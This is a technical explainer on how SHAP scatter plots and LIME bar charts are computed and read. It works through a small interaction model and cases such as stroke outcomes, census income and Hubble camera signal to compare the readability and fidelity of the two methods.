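# SHAP scatter plots and LIME explanations: how they are made, how readable they are, and how well they match the model

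## Explaining a prediction model with pictures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. For a given prediction, each method gives every input a number, called its attribution, that represents how far the input pushed the prediction up or down. Software draws these numbers as a scatter plot, a bar chart or highlighted words in a text. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, and researchers now apply both to models in medicine, lending and content moderation.

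### Models too large to read

A trained model is a formula, often a very large one, that turns a row of inputs into a prediction. A learning algorithm sets the numbers in the formula using past cases, and people then apply the formula to new ones. The inputs are called features, such as a patient's age, body mass index and blood pressure. The prediction may be an amount, such as the price of a house, or a probability, such as the chance that a patient has had a heart attack.

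Some models are short enough to read. A linear model with three features consists of three weights and a constant, so a reader can check its arithmetic by hand. A small decision tree, which sends each case through a few yes-or-no questions to a number at the end, fits on a page. The models that people usually want explained are much bigger. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the answers of many trees, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, count a forest of thousands of trees as a black box in practice. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplications. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that one prediction can take millions of multiplications and that no human can follow the path from input to output. The owner of such a model can print every weight, but the printout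 doesn't help anyone understand the prediction.

The usual way around this is to leave the finished model as it is and build a separate explanation of its outputs, which the literature calls a "post hoc" explanation. A post-hoc method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. Such methods alter some rows of data, run the model on the altered rows, and summarize the changes in output as a few numbers or a curve. LIME and the general form of SHAP both work this way. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

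Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also devised LIME, argued that separating the explanation from the model leaves the modeller free to use whatever predicts best. A team can also replace its model and keep the same kind of chart, or show different charts of the same model to different audiences. However, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) notes that model-agnostic methods do not guarantee that the explanation reflects how the model reaches its decisions. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls it somewhat contradictory to seek understanding of a model while refusing to look inside it, but makes an exception for auditors, who often have no access to its internals. That exception covers many real cases, but the objection is stronger for a developer who has access to the model's weights.

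Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model turned down a particular loan applicant. A global explanation summarises many predictions, such as how income affects the model's decisions across all applicants. LIME explanations are local. SHAP also explains one prediction at a time, but a SHAP scatter plot shows thousands of these local results together, with one dot per prediction, and readers use it as a global explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that local explanations of the same model may be inconsistent, because a flexible model may use a feature differently depending on the other features.

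### Additive models and interactions

Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates that dependence with two invented house-price models. Both models use only the house's size (big or small) and its location (good or bad).

| Location | Size | Model without interaction | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
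| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

The model without interaction starts from a price of 150,000 and adds 100,000 if the house is large and 50,000 if the location is good. The other model predicts the same prices except for large houses in good locations, where it predicts 100,000 more. Extra size therefore adds 100,000 to the predicted price in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so size no longer has a single effect. The additional 100,000 is due to size and location jointly. An interaction is this part of a model's output, in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another.

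An additive model has no interactions. Its output is a constant plus one function per feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Each function can bend as much as the data require, but it takes in a single feature, so it fits on a flat sheet with the feature's value across and the function's value up. That curve is a shape plot. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives an example from intensive care, a curve of the risk of death against a measure of blood oxygenation. Modellers usually shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero, and the constant takes up the difference. A reader can then predict by hand: find the patient's value on each plot, read off the heights, and add them to the constant. (For a probability, one fixed conversion follows at the end.)

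The shape plots therefore show the model exactly. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls such graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on survival prediction, defines a "glass-box" model as one that a collection of simple plots describes completely, and contrasts this with SHAP and LIME, which it treats as inexact. Some additive models also include a few terms for pairs of features, which are drawn as heatmaps. These are still exact but harder to read.

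A SHAP or LIME picture is a summary of a model's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a neural network that classed the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME's bar chart gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". Only the two words together make the sentence positive, but a chart with one bar per word cannot show a joint effect, so LIME splits the effect between them. Someone who saw only the chart could conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

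Glass-box models come with exact pictures, and on tabular data they can be about as accurate as other models, so it is fair to ask why anyone would use and explain another kind there. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten kinds of model identified past heart attacks among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. It scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person with a past heart attack above a random person without one. On the main set of features, an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with some pair terms, scored 0.843, and the best of the other nine scored 0.844. For text, however, Ribeiro and colleagues doubted that an additive model could handle even the vocabulary of ordinary sentences, let alone negation. Large networks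 now handle text and images, and they have no shape plots, so they need other kinds of explanation.

### A small model with one interaction

A model with two features is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let

f = x1 + x1·x2

where x1 and x2 vary independently and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The formula is the same as x1·(1 + x2), and the bracket makes the role of x2 plain: it sets the rate at which x1 counts. With x2 at 1, the output rises by 2 for each unit of x1. With x2 at 0 it rises by 1, and with x2 at −1 it does not move at all. In words, the effect of x1 depends on x2. No additive model can match this. Moving x2 from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x1 is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x1 is −1, whereas in an additive model the change would be the same in both cases.

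An older way to draw such a model is the partial dependence curve, which Molnar describes in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*. The analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on all the rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for each value of the feature gives the curve. For an additive model, the curve is the shape plot shifted by a constant. A weakness of the method is that when features are correlated, it averages over unrealistic cases, such as two-metre adults who weigh less than 50 kilograms. This problem cannot arise in the small model because x1 and x2 are independent.

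For x1, the x2 values average out to zero and the curve is a straight line with slope 1. This describes the typical case fairly well, but it doesn't show that the slope actually ranges from 0 to 2. The curve for x2 is worse. When x2 is fixed at 0.8, for example, the output is 1.8·x1, which averages to zero because x1 is negative as often as positive. The same happens at every other value of x2, so the curve is a flat line at zero, identical to that of a feature the model ignores.

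In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed avoiding this kind of cancellation by drawing a separate curve for each case instead of averaging. For x2, their plot would show straight lines that start from a single point at x2 = −1 and spread out to heights between −2 and 2 at x2 = 1. These lines make the interaction visible, but the plot is much busier than one flat line.

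### Legible, understood, true

Replacing a clean curve with a denser, more accurate plot trades readability for fidelity to the model, two qualities that discussions of "interpretable" plots often confuse. It helps to ask separately whether readers can make out the marks, whether they understand them, and whether the marks accurately represent the model.

Drawing errors can make a chart unreadable even when the attributions behind it are valid, as they were in the SHAP and LIME charts examined in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026). The charts were for texts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The standard plotting software drew the word labels backwards and, in the Arabic-based scripts, broke joined letters apart. Zia and Malik ran text-recognition software over 200 labels per language and compared the result with the original words. The character error rate, roughly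 the number of wrong characters per character of the original, was between 0.82 and 0.98. A rewrite of the plotting library in mid-2026 fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian without any change to SHAP or LIME.

A legible plot can still mislead. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a user looking at a scatter plot of blood pressure against its attribution in a model of diabetes progression. Most of the dots seem to be above zero, so the user concludes that blood pressure raises the predicted progression in most patients. A second chart, which stacks the dots so they are easier to count, shows that most are below zero. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but the mistake is easy to make because it is hard to count dots in a scatter plot. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even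 Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable standard for understanding. Readers understand an explanation if they know the model's output for the given input, and how strongly and in which direction each feature pushed it. The study rightly measured trust separately, because a person can trust a chart without understanding it.

How well an explanation matches the model is the hardest of the three to check, because most models offer no exact answer to compare it with. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got around this by running the explainers on their explainable boosting machine, whose own terms give the exact importance of every feature. LIME's ranking of the features never came close to the exact one, however many samples it used. Its top ten features overlapped with the true top ten at a Jaccard index (shared items divided by all distinct items on either list) of 0.45. The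 paper describes this as missing roughly half, but for two lists of ten, that index means about six features were shared and LIME missed about four. A model-agnostic version of SHAP did better, and improved as its sample grew. The comparison covers rankings over the whole survey population, so it doesn't show how far off any single LIME chart was, but a bar chart of LIME's top ten would have looked as tidy as a correct one.

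Readability is how easily a reader can get values and patterns out of a plot, which includes both legible marks and correct understanding. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A plot can have one without the other. The flat curve for x2 is easy to read but hides everything the model does with x2. The Urdu charts had sound numbers, but nobody could read their labels. Even a shape plot, which has perfect fidelity, may be hard to read. *BAM* (2026), which proposes additive models built from simpler curves, notes that the free-form curves of current additive models can be difficult to interpret on their own.

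### A proposal to score SHAP scatter plots

Readability is easier to measure than how well an explanation matches the model, at least for curves. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) found that the number of bends in a shape plot predicts well how much mental effort people report in reading it. (GAM stands for generalized additive model, the statistical term for an additive model.) They suggested extending the approach to SHAP and LIME. A SHAP scatter plot has no curve with bends to count, so they proposed two other measures, the area the dots cover and the average range of the SHAP values within intervals of the feature. They left both for future work, without giving a formula or testing them on readers.

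They also named two obstacles. The first is that, for advanced models, the plot may differ greatly from what the model actually does. This problem doesn't arise with shape plots, because the curve is part of the model itself. Neither proposed score would detect the difference, because both depend only on the dots. The second obstacle is that nobody can read exact values from such a scatter plot, and the participants in the 2024 experiment had to read exact values from the curves. A curve has one height above each value of the feature, but when a model has interactions, a SHAP scatter plot can have dots at many heights above the same value, so there is no single correct value to read.

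## How a SHAP scatter plot is made and read

The horizontal position of a dot in a SHAP scatter plot is the feature's value, which comes from the data. The dot's height is the feature's SHAP value, which the software computes from the model. The meaning of a difference in height between two dots depends on how the software computes SHAP values.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing a payoff in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they tested the rule by asking 52 members of the public to divide the winnings in a story. Three men win money by answering questions, and the prize depends only on the best score. A gets five questions right, B gets four and C gets none, so together they win $5. A's contribution depends on who arrived before him. Alone he brings in $5,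 but if B has already secured $4, A adds only $1. The Shapley value averages each player's contribution over all possible orders of arrival, which gives A $3, B $2 and C nothing. The most common answer among the 52 people agreed much better with this division than with those of LIME and another rival method.

In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The SHAP value of feature i is

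φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. Such a set is a coalition. Its value, v(S), is the model's average output when the features in S have the values of the case in question and the others are unknown. The square bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orders of entry in which exactly the members of S come before i. (|S|! counts the arrangements of the features before i, and (M − |S| − 1)! counts those of the features after it.)

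In any single order, the changes lead step by step from the baseline, with no feature known, to the prediction, with all of them known. They add up to the same total in every order, so their averages do too:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = f(x) − baseline

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations with one number per feature, only the Shapley values have this property and two others. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. The proof shows how to divide the payoff for a given v, but not how to obtain v.

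### Absent features and the cost of averaging

Few models can run with an input missing, so the software keeps the features in S at their actual values, copies the others from each row of a background dataset, runs the model on each resulting row and averages the outputs. This treats the features as independent. The alternative is to copy only from rows that resemble the case. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) showed that this divides credit between correlated features, even in a linear model.

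The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature. Clark, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, explained a model of the unwanted signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera. The model had 23 features, and so about 8.4 million coalitions. With their background dataset of 250 observations, a full calculation for one prediction would have taken about two billion runs of the model. The SHAP software library has several estimators that avoid the full calculation.

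The kernel estimator, from the 2017 paper, samples coalitions, computes v for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts v from which features are present. With the right weights on the coalitions, the coefficients are the Shapley values. A coalition of s features gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size, so the smallest and largest coalitions count most. The method works for any model, but a different sample of coalitions can give different values. The current default in SHAP's library also selects only the top ten features for each prediction. In a model with more features, some dots may land on zero only because the feature was not selected.

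The permutation estimator also works for any model. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, records each change in output, and then does the same in reverse order. According to SHAP's reference page, one pass in both directions gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two features. For other models, the software averages over several random orders. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* notes that the values always add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline, even when they are approximate. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

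*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a much faster method for models made of decision trees. It sends all the coalitions down the branches at once and tracks what proportion reaches each end point. For M features and T trees of depth D with at most L end points each, the work grows as T·L·D² instead of T·L·2ᴹ. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. SHAP's tree estimator can compute its averages from background rows or from the model's record of how many training rows went down each branch. It needs access to the model's internal structure and works only on trees, so it is not model-agnostic.

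For a model with as many features as the Hubble one, and the same background dataset, the estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Works on | Work for one prediction | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | any model | 523,500 model runs by default | yes |
| Permutation | any model | 12,000 model runs per pass | only if three or more features interact |
| Tree | tree models | one calculation on the trees | none |

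Speed matters because a scatter plot requires explaining hundreds or thousands of predictions. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that computing precise model-agnostic SHAP values for one dataset of kidney patients would have taken almost two days of processor time.

### The small model, dot by dot

In the model f = x1 + x1·x2, both features average zero and are independent, so the baseline is zero. There are four coalitions.

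| Known features | Average output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + x1·x2 |

If x1 enters first, it changes the output from 0 to x1, and x2 then adds x1·x2. If x2 enters first, it changes nothing, and x1 then brings in the whole of x1 + x1·x2. The averages over the two orders are

φ₁ = x1 + x1·x2/2

φ₂ = x1·x2/2

When x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, the prediction is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The SHAP values are 0.3 for x1 and −0.2 for x2, which add up to 0.1.

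So x1 gets full credit for the term that involves only x1, and the two features split the interaction equally. People seem to find an equal split natural. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a small decision tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk score from an average of 20 to 80. Most of them divided the 60 points evenly, or nearly so, when asked to split them between the two symptoms.

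In the scatter plot for x1, each dot's height is x1·(1 + x2/2). Cases with the same x2 lie on a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 0.5 when x2 is −1 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. A few thousand random cases fill the space between those two lines, forming a tilted bow-tie that narrows to a point at zero. At x1 = 1 the dots range from 0.5 to 1.5, and at x1 = 0.1 only from 0.05 to 0.15. The middle of the bow-tie follows a line of slope 1, which is also the partial dependence curve.

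The plot for x2 is also a bow-tie, but a level one. At x2 = 0.8, the heights of the dots range from −0.4 to 0.4, depending on x1. Their average is zero at every value of x2, like the flat partial dependence curve. But the dots spread visibly above and below zero, so a reader would not mistake x2 for a feature the model ignores, whose dots would all lie on the zero line.

Every dot in the knot at x2 = 0 has a height of zero because SHAP values measure departures from an average, and zero is the average value of x2. The output still changes with x2 there, in a direction that depends on x1, though the knot is easy to misread as showing that x2 has no effect.

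### What the software draws

The SHAP library's guide, *scatter plot*, uses a tree model that predicts from census data whether a person earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s. Its first plot has one dot for each of 1,000 people, with age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value of age on the vertical axis. A pale grey histogram along the bottom shows the distribution of ages. According to SHAP's reference page, a bar would span the full height of the plot only if it held all the dots, so low bars are normal. Grey ticks on the vertical axis mark cases where the feature's value is missing.

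When a feature such as type of employment takes only a few values, the dots pile up in thin columns. The software can shift each dot sideways by a small random amount, called jitter, and does so automatically for features it detects as categorical. A dot's horizontal position within its column then has no meaning. Users can also make the dots smaller or more transparent, so that crowded regions stand out, or trim the axes to a range such as the 1st to the 99th percentile. Trimming gives the remaining dots more room but hides outliers.

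The dots are all one colour by default. The user can colour them by a second feature, or let the software choose the one that seems to interact most strongly with the feature on the horizontal axis. The guide describes this choice as a guess. In the plot for x1, colouring by x2 would produce a fan, with high values of x2 at the top on the right and at the bottom on the left.

The units of the vertical axis are more confusing. The guide first says the age plot shows that the *probability* of earning over $50,000 rises between the ages of 20 and 40, but a few lines later it gives the units as log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A SHAP value of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 5% only to 12.5%. Dots at the same height can therefore represent different changes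 in probability. Calculating a person's probability requires adding the baseline and all of that person's SHAP values, then converting the sum from log-odds.

Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, converted SHAP values to factors on the odds in a study of 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. Their model predicted which patients would leave the hospital in a poor state. A blood-protein ratio above 1.5 had a SHAP value of about −0.3, which multiplies the odds of that outcome by e to the power −0.3, or 0.74. This lowers a risk of 20% to about 15.6%, whereas multiplying the risk itself by 0.74 would give 14.8%.

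A plot's scale depends on the model and the settings. By default, SHAP's tree estimator gives log-odds for a classifier from XGBoost, the library behind the census example, but probabilities for a random forest from the scikit-learn library. The default label on the vertical axis is "SHAP value", with no unit. The scale also affects how the dots are spread. If a model is additive in log-odds, age adds the same log-odds for everyone of the same age, so the dots form a thin curve on that scale. On a probability scale, the dots spread out because the same change in log-odds changes the probability more for a person near 50% than for one near 5%.

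### Trends, thresholds and thin data

The overall path of the dots is the easiest thing to read from a SHAP scatter plot. In the Japanese study, a plot for stroke severity showed the risk of a poor outcome rising with the severity score, with a threshold at three. When Nohara and colleagues drew a line through the mean height of the dots at each score, it nearly matched the partial dependence curve. For one blood test, the dots rose in nearly a straight line.

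Sharp bends often stand out, and some match facts known from other sources. Lundberg and colleagues trained a tree model on health records of 14,407 Americans from the early 1970s to predict their risk of death over the next twenty years. The plot for systolic blood pressure turns upward between 120 and 140 mmHg, where earlier medical research also found a rise in risk. In several of the Hubble plots, the unwanted signal jumps when the Sun's altitude passes zero degrees, which is the horizon, although the model's training data did not identify it as such.

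In a linear model with weight w, a feature's SHAP value is w·(x − mean of x), so the dots cross zero at the feature's average. This crossing is not a threshold in the model. If the feature is age, for example, explaining the same model against an older population moves the crossing to a higher age but leaves the slope unchanged. Differences in height between dots are therefore safer to interpret than the sign of a single dot.

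Clark and colleagues warn that the heights are not predictions. The SHAP guide makes this mistake with an age plot coloured by education, concluding that highly educated 20-year-olds are less likely to earn over $50,000 than other 20-year-olds. The plot shows only that being 20 lowers the model's prediction more for the highly educated. Their education has its own SHAP value, shown in a different plot, and that value may more than offset the difference.

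Readers should trust the ends of a plot less than the middle if few cases lie at the ends. Nohara and colleagues advise checking the histogram, because predictions are generally more accurate where data are dense. Clark and colleagues found that their plots often had more scatter at both extremes. An interaction can also widen the ends. The small model's cases are spread evenly, but its bow-ties are widest at the ends because the interaction is largest there.

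### Two readings of vertical spread

If a feature has no interactions, the model is a function of that feature plus a function of all the others. A given value of the feature then changes the output by the same amount whichever coalition the feature joins, so all cases with that value get the same SHAP value, and the dots form a thin curve. Mayer (2022) showed in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* that this curve is the partial dependence curve, shifted up or down. If the dots above one value lie at different heights, the model must contain an interaction. This is the usual reading, and the SHAP documentation teaches it.

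In the mortality model, for example, many people had a blood pressure of 180 mmHg, but the SHAP values for that reading ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. The model outputs the logarithm of the risk, so the same reading multiplied the predicted risk by 1.2 for some people and by 1.8 for others. Colouring the dots by age showed that age explained most of the spread, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

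Lundberg and colleagues caution that colour can only suggest a cause of the spread. Confirming it requires SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its share of each pair's effect. In the small model, x1's own effect is x1, and its share of the pair's effect is x1·x2/2. Plotting only x1's own effect gives a straight line instead of the bow-tie. The blood-pressure plot in the 2018 paper, from a similar mortality model, also lost nearly all its spread when Lundberg and colleagues removed the interactions.

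Colour helps less when a feature interacts with many others, because trends in the coloured dots are then hard to identify (*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, 2023). The shapiq library can instead plot only the interaction value of one chosen pair of features against either of the two, as shown in shapiq's *Scatter Plot*.

Dots with the same feature value can spread vertically for reasons other than an interaction in the model. The kernel estimator can cause spread through sampling error or its limit of ten features. Correlated features can also cause it if the software fills in absent values from similar rows. Changing from log-odds to probabilities can create spread too, so an interaction on one scale may not exist on the other.

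Clark and colleagues interpret spread differently. They trained random forests on 8,640 exposures, separately for each of the camera's filters, to find what drives the unwanted signal. Where a plot has conspicuous scatter, they write, the model "does not have a stable grasp" of the relationship, and readers should treat any trend very cautiously. A reliable relationship should give a tight trend. They shade a band covering roughly the central 90% of the dots and regard any line that fits inside it as compatible with the result.

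This is wrong as a general rule about models, because a trained model of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. The small model contains no uncertainty, yet the dots in its plot for x2 are widely scattered and show no trend. A flat, rising or falling line could fit inside a band around those dots. A reader who followed the rule would conclude that the effect of x2 is unknown, although each unit of x2 changes the output by exactly x1.

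Some of the scatter in the Hubble plots probably also has a physical cause. In several filters, much of the signal comes from airglow, a faint light that the upper atmosphere gives off when sunlight excites it. A telescope that points close to the Earth's edge looks through more atmosphere, so the Sun's altitude should matter more for those exposures. A model that had learned this correctly would produce scatter in the plot for the Sun's altitude.

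The cautious reading makes more sense as a claim about the data. A flexible model trained on few cases also fits accidents of the sample, many of which involve particular combinations of features and which the model therefore learns as interactions. The spread is then a true property of this model, but training on another sample would have produced a different spread. Clark and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because one filter had only 261 exposures for 23 features, and they could not avoid some overfitting in the filters with the fewest exposures.

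A single plot can't distinguish a real interaction from an accidental one, but retraining can. An analyst can refit the model on random resamples of the data and recompute the SHAP values for the same cases. If each dot stays near its original height, the data support the interaction. If the dots change places from one fit to the next, the model has not learned a stable relationship, and Clark and colleagues' caution is justified. A thin curve needs the same test, because an additive model produces one from any dataset, however small.

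## How a LIME explanation is made and read

LIME explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model, usually linear, to the results. This simple model is called the local surrogate, and its coefficients set the lengths of the bars in a LIME chart.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

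explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G, such as the linear models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The formula therefore has one term for fidelity and another for readability, though it reduces readability to something like the number of features in the chart. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

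L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The surrogate takes z′ as input, a simplified version of z, such as a list of the words z still contains. The weighting function πₓ is the kernel, D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to x has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

In practice, the software takes six steps:

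1. Alter the input at random to make a large number of copies.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the input.
4. Select K features. The 2016 paper uses the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only the selected features.
6. Draw the coefficients as bars, longest first.

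The library differs from the paper in some details. According to LIME's reference documentation, the defaults for a table are 5,000 copies and ten features. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the software adds them one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients. The default kernel width, σ, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The code, as hosted on Hugging Face, divides the squared distance by 2σ² instead of the paper's σ².

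How long LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mostly on the model. On a laptop in 2016, it took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for an image-classification network.

### Altering texts, images and tables

For a text, LIME deletes words at random and fits the surrogate using only which words remain as input. A word's coefficient estimates how much its presence adds to the probability of the class. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proved that LIME's explanations are meaningful when the model is linear or a simple decision tree.

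For an image, LIME divides the picture into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out some of them. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble the values from another attribution method, integrated gradients, summed over each patch. Greying out patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as retro, which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of patches.

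A table has no obvious equivalent of a deleted word, so LIME uses training data to choose the altered values. By default it cuts each continuous feature into four bins with a quarter of the data in each. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the rest of the procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each copy, the software picks a bin at random for every feature, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. In place of this value, the surrogate is given a 1 if the feature is in the same bin as in the original input and a 0 if it is not.

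This is why the bars in a default chart have labels such as "0.00 < x1 <= 0.50" instead of "x1". For a categorical feature, the label gives the category, as in "odor=foul". The software draws each feature's value independently, so the copies may combine values that never occur together in real data.

Users can turn the binning off. The surrogate then sees the numbers themselves, and its coefficients are slopes.

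### Slopes and contributions

Take the small model f = x1 + x1·x2 at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, where its output is 0.1. Suppose that binning is off and that the copies lie symmetrically around this point. If u and v are the changes in x1 and x2 from the original input, the output for a copy is

f = 0.1 + 0.2·u + 0.5·v + u·v

The last term, the interaction, is positive as often as negative for any given u, so it does not tilt the fitted plane in either direction. The surrogate is therefore 0.1 + 0.2·u + 0.5·v, and the chart shows bars of 0.2 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

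*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains a LIME coefficient as a slope, the rate at which the predicted output changes with the feature. In the example, raising x2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05, yet the SHAP value of x2 is −0.2. The signs can differ because raising x2 would raise the output, but x2 is currently far below its average, which lowers the output.

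Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert a slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from a reference value, for which they use the mean:

contribution = slope × (value − mean)

Both means are zero here, so x1 contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and x2 contributes 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4. The signs now agree with those of the SHAP values, 0.3 and −0.2, but the sizes differ.

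The converted values add up to −0.3, although the prediction is 0.1 above the baseline. They measure the change in the *surrogate's* output between the average input and this one. The surrogate has no interaction term, so at the average input it gives 0.4, while the model gives 0. If the model were linear, the surrogate would match it, and the converted values would equal the SHAP values.

The library's code divides each feature by its standard deviation before the fit, so its slopes are per standard deviation. In the example, they would be about 0.12 and 0.29. This conversion therefore needs distances from the mean in standard deviations too. SelfExplainML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* describes a chart that avoids confusion by showing both the coefficient, as a thin stem, and the effect, as a bar.

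### What a binned bar measures

With the default bins, a bar is neither a slope nor a contribution in the sense above. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for its length when the kernel is very wide:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average output in the bin − average output overall)

where p is the number of bins. This is the same as the average output for copies inside the bin minus the average for copies outside it. A bar of 0.3 labelled "0.00 < x1 <= 0.50" therefore means that the model's output is about 0.3 higher, on average, when x1 is in that range than when it is elsewhere.

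A tutorial in LIME's repository checks one such bar against the model. A random forest gives a particular mushroom a probability of 1.0 of being poisonous, and the bar for "odor=foul" is roughly 0.25. Replacing the foul smell with each of the other smells, weighted by how common they are, lowers the average probability to 0.77, so the bar is about right. But the drop depends on the replacement. With no smell at all, the probability falls to 0.70, while with any of the other seven smells it falls only to between 0.86 and 0.89.

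The bins have a large effect in the small model. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.8, with exact quartiles and the default kernel, the bars are about 0.30 for x1 and −0.03 for x2. The bar for x2 is close to zero because the positive and negative effects of x2 nearly cancel out across the copies, which is also why its partial dependence curve is flat.

The value 0.5 also lies on the edge of a bin. If x1 were 0.51, it would fall into the next bin, and its bar would jump from 0.30 to 0.91. The SHAP value would only rise from 0.3 to 0.306. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME explanations depend only on which bins the input falls into, so they are stable inside a bin but can change completely across an edge.

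### Reading the standard output

For a classifier, the library's display has three parts. The first is a small bar chart of the model's class probabilities, and it is the only part that comes directly from the model. Reading it first makes sense because the remaining bars explain one of these probabilities.

The second part is the two-sided bar chart, which shows features that count towards the class being explained on one side and features that count against it on the other. LIME works with probabilities, so a bar of 0.24 means 24 percentage points, whereas SHAP values for a classifier are often in log-odds. With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately, and a feature can count towards one class and against another.

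The third part is a table of the input's actual feature values, which is useful because a bar's label gives only a range. By default the table lists only the features in the chart. The model may still use a feature that isn't listed, since that feature may have missed the cut-off for the number of features shown.

The tutorial uses a chart with two features to explain why a random forest classifies a flower as the species setosa with a probability of 1.0. Raising the petal width to 1.5 cm lowers the probability to 0.48, raising the petal length to 3.5 cm lowers it to 0.55, and doing both lowers it to 0.03. The separate drops, 0.52 and 0.45, add up to the joint drop of 0.97, so a separate bar for each feature describes the model fairly here. Checks like this take only a few runs of the model and can reveal an interaction that the chart doesn't show.

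For text classifiers, the display also highlights words in the original text, using the colours of the classes they support. Ribeiro and colleagues used this to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The highlighted words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers have to recognise for themselves that such words are irrelevant, because the highlighting only shows which words influenced the prediction.

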